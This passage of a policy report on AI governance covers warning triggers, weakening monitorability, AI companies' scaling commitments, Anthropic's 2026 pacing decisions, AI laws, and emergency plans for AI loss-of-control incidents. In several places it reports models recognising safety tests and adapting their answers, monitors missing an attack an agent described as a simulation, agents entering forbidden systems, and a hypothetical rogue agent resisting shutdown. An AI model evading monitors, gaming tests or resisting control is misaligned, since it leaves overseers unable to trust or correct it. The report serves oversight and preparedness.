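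Governments can save time by approving a response before they need it. Some already do this with unemployment benefits, which they extend automatically once unemployment passes a set rate. An automatic response will sometimes follow a faulty reading, so it should be easy for officials to reverse. For example, hospitals could suspend their agents' internet access automatically and leave the minister to decide whether to withdraw the agents altogether.

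### False alarms and missed warnings

A more sensitive trigger catches more dangers but also raises more false alarms. Suppose an alarm goes off in 90% of the months when a hospital's agents are doing something dangerous and in 5% of the months when they are not. If one month in 100 is dangerous, over 1,000 months the alarm will catch nine dangers, miss one, and go off about 50 times in safe months. Only about 15% of the alarms will be real, even though the alarm is fairly accurate, because safe months are so much more common.

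Staff who have checked dozens of false alarms may stop looking. One solution is to respond only when two alarms go off together. If the second alarm is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent, the pair will raise only two or three false alarms in 1,000 months, but it will miss about two of the ten dangers instead of one. At £20,000 per false alarm, the hospital should wait for both alarms only if missing a danger costs less than about £1 million. If a miss would cost £10 million, the hospital is much better off accepting the false alarms.

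The ministry can avoid part of this trade-off by matching the response to the strength of the warning, as the Schiphol plan does. An engineer might spend an hour reading logs after one alarm, and the hospital might disconnect the agents after two. The calculation for two alarms also fails if both tend to miss the same dangers. For example, two monitors that rely on an agent's written reasoning could both miss an attack that the agent describes as a simulation, as one of Anthropic's monitors did with Mythos 5.

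### Indicators that people can bend or hide

When an indicator triggers restrictions, the people it restricts have a reason to influence it. A developer facing extra rules at 16 hours would prefer a reading of 15, and it often controls the model and the information about it, and sometimes the wording of the result. METR drafted the summary of its Mythos 5.2 evaluation, and Anthropic could then review and edit it before METR signed off. METR disclosed this, and nothing suggests that the edits misled anyone. Even so, a government should not let a public trigger depend on text that the regulated company can change.

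Secrecy can also keep outsiders from checking signposts and the thresholds that AI companies set for their own models. METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic was heavily redacted, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence. Companies have some good reasons to keep details private, because rivals and attackers read these reports too. Governments could require that their own evaluators see the full evidence, even if the public sees only whether the indicator has passed the trigger.

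Models can also distort test results. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that its newer models can often recognise a test and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. A model might therefore score well because it is safe or only because it detected the test. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but the ministry should also use evidence from agents' ordinary work.

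Indicators can conflict even when nobody is interfering with them. OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text show a recent break from the earlier trend, while two broader capability indices do not. METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, which would explain the discrepancy. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as only a hypothesis. A planner watching just one of these indicators would be alarmed or reassured without knowing that others conflicted with it.

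### When monitors see less

Planners who distrust tests can monitor agents in use, but this too is becoming harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Often, a second AI model reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

When testing new models before release, AISI has tracked the properties that make monitoring them possible. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Researchers at OpenAI also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable (Pachocki, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*,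 2026). AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

When monitors catch a smaller share of incidents, a signpost can improve while the danger grows. Suppose a hospital's monitors catch 80% of its agents' attempts to reach forbidden systems and report 40 in a month, which means there were about 50 attempts. A year later, with newer agents, the monitors catch only 40% and report 30. Attempts have risen by half, to about 75, even though reports have fallen by a quarter. An official who saw only the reports might give the agents more freedom.

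The ministry therefore needs to measure the monitors as well as the agents. Each month, a separate team could stage 100 break-in attempts modelled on real incidents and record how many the monitors catch. If the figure fell below 90, hospitals would narrow the agents' access until it recovered. The ministry should also choose signposts that fail for different reasons. For example, network records show which computers an agent contacted, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning, and complaints from patients or other hospitals do not depend on the agent's own records. If none of these signposts is reliable enough, the ministry should keep the agents' access narrow from the beginning, since it cannot count on a warning.

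## Conditional commitments by AI companies and governments

A health ministry can limit what agents do in its own hospitals, but it has no control over which models AI companies train next. It depends instead on what the companies have promised and what the law requires. Many of the promises are if-then commitments, in which an organisation says it will take a stated action if a stated condition arises. These work like the triggers of an adaptive policy, except that outsiders rely on them and must be able to tell whether the organisation has kept them.

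### What a usable promise contains

Suppose a company that supplies AI agents to hospitals promises to cut the agents' internet access if they stray outside their permitted systems too often. The promise needs a way to measure this. For example, an outside laboratory could run 100 tests a month that tempt the agents to stray, with three or more failures counting as too many. The supplier must then cut the connection within 24 hours. Its head of safety makes that decision, and the sales director cannot overrule it. If nobody acts in time, the supplier pays the hospitals a penalty of £5 million.

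A weakness in any of these parts can make the whole promise useless. A supplier that runs its own test can choose easy temptations, and one that promises only "appropriate measures" can hardly ever break its word. The penalty also has to cost more than the promise does. If keeping the promise costs C and outsiders would discover a breach with probability q, the penalty F deters a breach only when

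q × F > C

If cutting the connection would cost the supplier £2 million in sales and outsiders would discover half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed £4 million. At the same rate of discovery, the penalty for an AI company that would lose $500 million by delaying a model would have to exceed $1 billion.

### What three companies have promised

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three have since rewritten their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company's policy page still listed it as current on 2 December. The table compares it with OpenAI's April 2025 revision and Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision.

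| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for AI that speeds up AI research | AI could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of AI | At the "Critical" level, AI outdoes human research scientists, or a new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI speeds up progress substantially, or could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams |
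| Promised response | Security projects, full logs of AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Tighter security, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Agents that might resist control | Report on their abilities, their tendencies and how the company monitors them | Study long-range autonomy and self-replication, with no fixed trigger | Automatically monitor the model's written reasoning |

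Anthropic's trigger is the more sensitive of the two numerical triggers. The company explains that doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, a normal year brings ninefold progress, and a year at double the pace brings 81-fold progress (9 × 9). METR's November estimate put Anthropic's pace at about twice the historical rate, which is very close to the threshold. This does not prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the estimate is rough and the policy compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. The threshold also counts as met only if Anthropic itself determines that it is.

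None of the three has a firm stopping rule for agents that might resist control. Google DeepMind's promise relies on the model's written reasoning, which the UK AI Security Institute has found is becoming weaker evidence. OpenAI treats long-range autonomy as a research subject, so a worrying result does not automatically require any safeguard.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The largest change since 2023 is in what a company will commit to doing alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a third version that separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally,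 but it has promised to stay in line with them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

Under the industry recommendation, for example, a company with AI that automates research should make a strong argument that even a government-backed team could not steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security projects and publish the results. That plan is easier to fulfill than the recommendation, because a company can finish a security project without making its model secure.

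Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to every company. If each waits until it is confident that the others will stop too, they can all keep their promises without stopping.

The earlier version had a narrower exception, under which Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that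 its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Other changes loosened some commitments and tightened others. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion and model autonomy as risks, each with its own levels. The 2025 version dropped persuasion and kept only self-improvement from the autonomy category. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September 2025 and extended its reviews to some internal uses of AI. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, publicly grades itself against a safety roadmap, and in some cases submits the reports to outside reviewers. These additions make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, but it describes the roadmap's contents as public goals, not hard commitments. It has also issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026, so anyone relying on a particular clause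 has to check whether each new version keeps it.

### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three restrictions. He described them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as voluntary first steps towards a law he would like to see. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Finally, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making future models more capable.

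These decisions were discretionary rather than required by a written trigger. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had recently decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. He adds that no incident prompted the delay. Ending the delay is also a matter of judgment. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei could extend it if he and his colleagues are not satisfied with their progress by January.

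Discretion lets managers act on a worry that nobody thought to write down. But they are also free to stop, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has met a standard that only Anthropic can see.

The 14-day wait is the closest of the three to an if-then commitment, because anyone with access to the records could count the days. But Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and when training has ended. To close that gap, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that before using a model internally for anything but safety tests, a developer send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights to identify that exact version. The waiting period would run from that date. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was exempt would face a penalty, and the auditor could permit early use of a named model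 to deal with an emergency. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems take longer to appear.

### How much time the restrictions buy

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects with its model of how AI speeds up AI research. The model gives a wide range of possible arrival dates, and the project reports the median shift from each measure. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results for the training delay and the waiting period. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), also uses the project's model.

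| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
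| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The six-week delay achieves so little because only the training run stops. Researchers keep looking for better methods, which they can use in the model they start in January. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than 2–3 days. A waiting period does more because it applies again to each new model, but research continues meanwhile with the previous model, which, as Gould and Bostock point out, is only slightly worse.

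Both sets of results come from the same project's modelling, so they are not independent. They also assume more than Anthropic has promised. The figures for the 14-day wait are for a company that maintains the wait throughout the period in which AI automates research, whereas Anthropic calls the wait an experiment. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

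Amodei had argued in September that slowing down could provide an extra year or two. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.1 days if the wait lasts 60 days, and by 2.6 days if it lasts 14. If the return keeps falling as the wait grows, a one-year delay would require a wait of at least 174 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that superintelligence is six model generations away, so six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

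These calculations fairly test whether the restrictions slow AI down, but the training delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even though it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. Nobody outside the company can yet judge whether the delay is worthwhile.

### Limits that several companies could share

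In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that every leading developer could adopt. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that companies would agree not to cross a given level of pretraining loss, among other measures, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve.

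Pretraining loss measures how badly a newly trained model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right continuation a 25% chance would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options.

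A limit on pre-training perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, gives a company's commitment a numerical threshold. Most company policies lack one, but this threshold covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers teach a model skills such as writing code, so a company could respect the limit and still produce a far more capable agent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could manipulate the score. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. They consider the limit worth having, but only alongside stronger measures.

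The monitoring milestone may be harder to agree on than the loss limit. If models keep becoming harder to monitor, developers will either stay below the limit for a long time or be tempted to lower the milestone. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would not require agreement about whether a model is safe, but it would hold back research that everyone considers harmless.

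### How the law adapts

Laws can attach penalties that voluntary policies lack. The three most relevant ones deal with incidents and revisions as follows:

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
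| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Means of revision | The Commission can change the computing threshold, and the code is due for review at least every two years | A state agency recommends new definitions every year from 2027 | A new state office reports every year |

The EU Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can change that figure without a new law, which matters because developers keep getting more from the same computing power. The code of practice is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

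SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise legally binding but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic states in its scaling policy that it handles requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance documents, so breaking the scaling policy would not necessarily break the law. A $1 million fine would also be trivial for a company that had just raised $81 billion on the stock market, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

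The reporting duties also have gaps. Most incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal, which injured nobody, would probably have counted as a reportable incident only if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, found that the main AI frameworks have procedures for revision but do not specify what information should trigger them. The EU AI Act, for instance, does not make clear what evidence would move a use of AI onto or off its high-risk list. They do not regard this as a serious defect, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every development in a complex system. The drawback is that regulators can revise the law but are never required to. A regulator could commit to a fixed trigger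 for review, such as within 30 days of any break-in by an AI agent, and still decide for itself what to change.

Rules that are easy to revise are also easy to remove. Kolt and colleagues list President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI among the adaptable frameworks, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Amodei wants an American law that would let the government block both the release and the internal use of a dangerous model. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants the law to serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. Amodei also asks for a defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this blocking power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature.

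### What happens after prevention fails

These promises and laws all focus on preventing or reporting harm. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies and governments have barely planned how they would respond together if prevention failed. A company's policy might specify when its staff should restrict a model, but the cloud provider, the electricity company and the regulator would not know what the others were about to do.

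Some possible incidents do not fit any one category. Isaak Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself, leaving the level of danger unclear. Another is a cyberattack that disables the safety procedures of a biological laboratory. A policy with separate thresholds for hacking and biology has no clear instruction for a hacking incident that becomes a biological one.

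Other fields already have ways to coordinate. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear operators share a scale for describing accidents, so they don't have to agree on terms during an emergency. These arrangements took decades to build and often followed disasters. Governments have started to coordinate on AI. In September 2026, the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would resemble the back channel that participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted.

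Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan listing what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and conflicts, and test the plans in exercises. A company with a good plan could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A company that failed to act when its own trigger was reached could lose money it had deposited in advance as a bond.

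Suppose a rogue agent is running on rented computers and attacking the electricity grid. The AI company has filed a plan to investigate for 24 hours before asking anyone to shut the agent down. The cloud provider will disconnect a customer only at the AI company's request. The electricity company can operate the grid manually for 12 hours. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave the grid unprotected for 12 hours. With a registry, anyone could find the conflict by reading three documents, and all three organisations would have good reason to fix it.

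### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Mengesha also cites experiments to show that uncertainty about dangerous thresholds undermines cooperation. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published the main ones in 2012 and 2014. Groups of ten people decided how much of their own money to put into a common pool, and everyone lost a large sum if the pool fell short of a threshold. Before contributing, players could propose a target and make non-binding pledges.

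When players knew that the threshold was 150 units, most groups reached it. When it could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed and the loss became almost certain. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrow.

Uncertainty about how much safety spending is needed can remove each company's reason to contribute. Suppose ten AI companies must together spend £100 million on safety to prevent an accident that would cost each of them £30 million. If each pays £10 million, none has a reason to drop out, because it would save £10 million and lose £30 million. Now suppose the required amount is equally likely to be anything from £50 million to £150 million. Within that range, an extra £1 million lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. This is worth £3 million to the ten companies together but only £0.3 million to the company that pays, so each prefers to keep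 its money. If the range is £w million wide, an extra £1 million is worth £30/w million to the company that spends it, so paying makes sense for a single company only if the range is narrower than £30 million.

Mengesha says that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of the threshold are uncertain. The 2012 experiment supports this only for location, because players still cooperated when they did not know how large the loss would be. For AI, this suggests that finding where control starts to fail may do more for cooperation than refining estimates of how bad the result would be.

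The experiments also raise a problem for the registry. The players told one another what they planned to give, but they still gave too little when the range of possible thresholds was wide. Filing plans should work well for the electricity grid, where everyone gains from making the plans fit. It will do much less to persuade a company to bear a large cost that mostly benefits others, such as stopping a profitable model, so the registry needs its bonds for those commitments.

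### Secrecy, cheap promises and competition

An attacker who saw a filed plan could learn how far to go without setting off a response. Mengesha would therefore publish the scenarios but show the plans only to the authority and the organisations that need them. The public would then have to trust the authority to notice a poor plan. A compromise would be to publish whether each organisation had filed a plan and how it performed in the latest exercise.

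Mengesha suggests that openness without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially, but also warns that organisations may file impressive plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out. Exercises can test whether they have the means. For example, an electricity company that claims it can switch to manual control in two hours can be asked to do it on a quiet Sunday. Intention is harder to test, because a company willing to run an exercise may not be willing to carry out a real shutdown, which costs far more. Few companies would volunteer for a $1 billion bond to show they mean it, but a smaller bond could still work for promises that cost less to keep, such as telling an affected government about a break-in within 24 hours.

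Competition is the most serious obstacle. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies stated that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the automation of AI research. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a substantial concession. Yet Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors did not see the delay as a disaster. They might react very differently to a much longer pause, or to one that a rival exploited.

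Mengesha proposes starting with whoever is willing, in one country or one industry, and using compatible procedures so that others can join later. This approach is realistic for plans that need only a few participants. For example, a health ministry, its hospitals and two suppliers of agents could exchange shutdown plans this year without waiting for China or for every AI company. The approach would not work for a limit on training, because any developer that stayed outside could keep training and take the others' customers.

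## Emergency plans and resilient infrastructure

Agreements don't stop a developer who hasn't signed them from releasing a dangerous agent, or a developer who keeps to them from making a mistake. Once forecasts, warning signs and commitments have failed, a government has to rely on its emergency plans and on resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock, keep essential functions going and recover. Hengesbaugh (2026) observes in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have tested plans for cyberattacks, but few have updated them to cover AI incidents.

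The most detailed official advice is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for companies that train or test advanced agents. (NIST sets technical standards, and CISA is the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure.) The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. If a criminal directs an agent to attack a hospital, that is therefore an ordinary cyberattack rather than a control incident.

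Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the federal recommendations the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the isolated environments in which companies test models. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The objection has some force, because a hospital whose systems an agent has entered must wait to hear from the developer.

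Otherwise, governments would have to rely largely on rules they wrote for cyberattacks and other emergencies:

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who coordinates | The FBI investigates and CISA helps victims, under a 2016 directive | A lead department, with ministers meeting in the COBR crisis committee | Member states, whose crisis authorities share a network called EU-CyCLONe |
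| When operators of essential services must report | A 2022 law tells CISA to require reports within 72 hours | 72 hours under 2018 regulations; a 2025 bill proposed a first notice within 24 | First warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 |
| Most serious grade | Level 5 of 0–5 | Category 1 of 1–6 | "Large-scale": beyond one state's capacity, or a significant impact on at least two |
| Emergency powers | Grid orders lasting up to 15 days | Emergency regulations lasting up to 30 days | The Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |

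China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Being listed in the plan does not show how well officials would respond to such an incident.

### Noticing the incident and reporting it

Suppose agents from one supplier help run an electricity network and several hospitals, and the agents start switching network equipment that they have no permission to control. The supplier can read the agents' reasoning, and the electricity company can see its equipment, but the government can see neither.

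*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detecting these incidents depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Detection is even harder for models that anyone can download, because people can modify and run them unobserved. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that detection has fallen behind what agents can do, and that agents must be detected before anyone can contain them.

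The electricity company can reduce its dependence on the supplier. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) suggests that infrastructure operators learn to tell agents' traffic from other traffic and watch for unusual patterns across the whole system. The company could then notice the strange switching without access to anyone's reasoning logs.

Notification is difficult because the organisation that must report first may know least about the cause. In most of Europe, the electricity company would have to report a serious disruption within one to three days, but it might know only that equipment was behaving abnormally. California normally gives the developer 15 days to report, and the Australian government did not hear about the Medicare breach for 83 days. A contract could close much of this gap by requiring the supplier to phone the electricity company's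 control room within an hour of stopping an agent for unauthorised actions.

An incident that crosses borders needs more than direct contact between companies. Chatham House proposes using existing institutions, since they can act without waiting for states to negotiate a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. No body has an equally obvious role in responding to an agent that disrupts hospitals in several countries.

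### Grading the incident and finding the cause

Officials use a severity grade to decide whom to alert and which powers to use. Level 5 on the American scale is a national emergency, while Category 5 on the British scale covers incidents such as an attack on a small organisation, so British and American officials would need to specify which scale they meant.

Both scales also focus mainly on the harm an incident causes or threatens, which is hard to judge when an agent is spreading but has done little so far. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should lead to an emergency response. Recent American proposals have the same problem. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes recommendations in California for a power to order an immediate shutdown. It also describes the SAFE AI Act, a federal outline that includes emergency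 authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Neither had become law by late November 2026, and neither summary explains what evidence would be enough to use these powers.

Engineers can check within minutes whether the agents have reached a second organisation and whether they stopped when told to. These two facts would make a better first test than an estimate of danger. If the agents in the example have reached a hospital and ignored a stop command, the incident should go to ministers even if there has been no power cut.

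Finding the cause takes longer. The supplier's logs probably record it, but In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, warns that tracing an AI failure to its cause can take weeks. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The electricity company can disconnect the agents before it knows whether a hacker, a bad instruction or the agents themselves caused the failure.

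Some emergency powers depend on the cause of the emergency. American law counts threats such as solar storms as grid security emergencies, but a digital threat qualifies only if it involves a malicious act. If AI agents threatened the grid by pursuing a task recklessly but without malice, the energy secretary's power to issue orders in a grid security emergency might not apply. Congress could solve this by defining the emergency by its effect on the grid.

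Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also makes the response depend on the cause. For an accident, such as agents that interact too fast for people to follow, he recommends "circuit-breakers", which are automatic interruptions that operators can quickly reset. Against an AI that is deliberately resisting control, he recommends escalating measures that leaders authorise one by one. Each approach has three classes:

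| Class | Accident | Deliberate resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic stops, isolation, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, defensive AI |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks and denying computing power |
| 2 | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage, to prevent something worse |

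Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, so officials cannot tell from it which column they are in. Starting with circuit-breakers is safest in both cases, because a mistaken interruption is much easier to undo than a mistaken national shutdown.

### Cutting the agents off

In the example, the supplier can withdraw the agents' access to the model, the cloud provider can stop the computers they run on, and the electricity company can close their connection to its network. The electricity company should act first because it needs no one's permission and will know at once whether the switching has stopped. This protects the electricity network, but the hospitals still depend on the supplier and cloud provider to stop the agents. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported in December that CISA had issued new guidance on such defences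 as AI-driven attacks became more common.

Shutting down a whole data centre does more harm to bystanders than shutting down a single AI system. Jackson points out that one data centre may run AI for many organisations, and that its design makes it hard to pick out one customer's misbehaving system. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruption at a data centre could spread to other critical systems. An official who shut down a data centre to protect the grid might therefore stop an ambulance service that had nothing to do with the incident.

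Legal authority is often unclear too. Firefighters may cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson notes that cutting it to a data centre suspected of hosting a harmful agent is much more complex. Even with authority, responders who had not prepared with local firms might not work out in time what to switch off. British ministers could issue emergency regulations, which Parliament must approve within seven days. The European Commission's power over models would help to get one off the market but would not stop a copy running on somebody's own computers.

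Gruetzemacher likens circuit-breakers to trading halts on stock exchanges. In the United States, for most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the main share index stops trading for 15 minutes. The threshold is set in advance, so nobody has to debate it during a panic. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 but suspended it within a week, after it had ended trading early on two days and apparently encouraged investors to sell before the next halt. A hospital that limits how many orders an agent can place in an hour, for example, should test whether staff or agents would rush through work as they approached the limit.

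### Working by hand and informing the public

Manual operation has helped utilities recover from real cyberattacks. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The hackers had also damaged equipment that the companies needed for remote control, so some manual work continued for months.

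The Ukrainian companies still had people who knew how to do this. Jackson recommends keeping manual or older systems available, though they are less efficient and cost money to maintain alongside AI. These backups will rarely match the normal service. If hospitals scheduling by hand can book only 40% of their operations, the health ministry should decide beforehand which patients come first, rather than leave each hospital to choose during the crisis.

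The United States, the United Kingdom and EU countries can send emergency alerts to mobile phones, but phone networks need electricity. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, many people lost mobile service and turned to battery-powered radios. A plan should therefore include broadcasters with generators. Jackson warns that criminals may use AI to impersonate officials after a disaster, so the plan should also give the public a way to check that a message is genuine.

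The first announcement should tell people which services work, what to do, and that the cause is unknown. The electricity company is the best source on when power will return. A government that blames a foreign culprit on the first day may have to retract the accusation after the supplier has read its logs.

### Recovering and learning

Reconnecting the agents too early would recreate the emergency. Gruetzemacher advises neutralising the threat before relaxing containment, and warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies on other devices. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. The electricity company could restore its network under manual control, reconnect the agents in read-only mode, and return their permissions one substation at a time.

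Recovering from a simple fault can take a great deal of labour, even when there has been no attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike corrected the update within hours, but people had to repair the machines by hand. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion in costs to American firms and roughly $13 billion worldwide.

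An independent body should investigate after an emergency. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, can review major incidents at the request of the European Commission or EU-CyCLONe. Britain can hold a public inquiry, which often takes years. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

Reviews should also cover near misses, which offer lessons with less harm than disasters do. Bureau of AI reports that a proposed American law, the FRONTIER Act, would add civil penalties for them. If companies were fined for the near miss itself, they would have a reason to record fewer. American aviation regulators do roughly the opposite, waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots promptly report. Regulators of AI agents would learn more from a law that penalized companies for concealing near misses rather than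 for having them.

### Three arguments for resilience

Jackson argues that resilience helps countries compete. He expects "normal AI accidents", a term based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable when complex systems have little slack. He therefore argues that the country that gains most from AI will be the one with the largest benefits after subtracting the harm from accidents, which may not be the country that develops advanced AI first.

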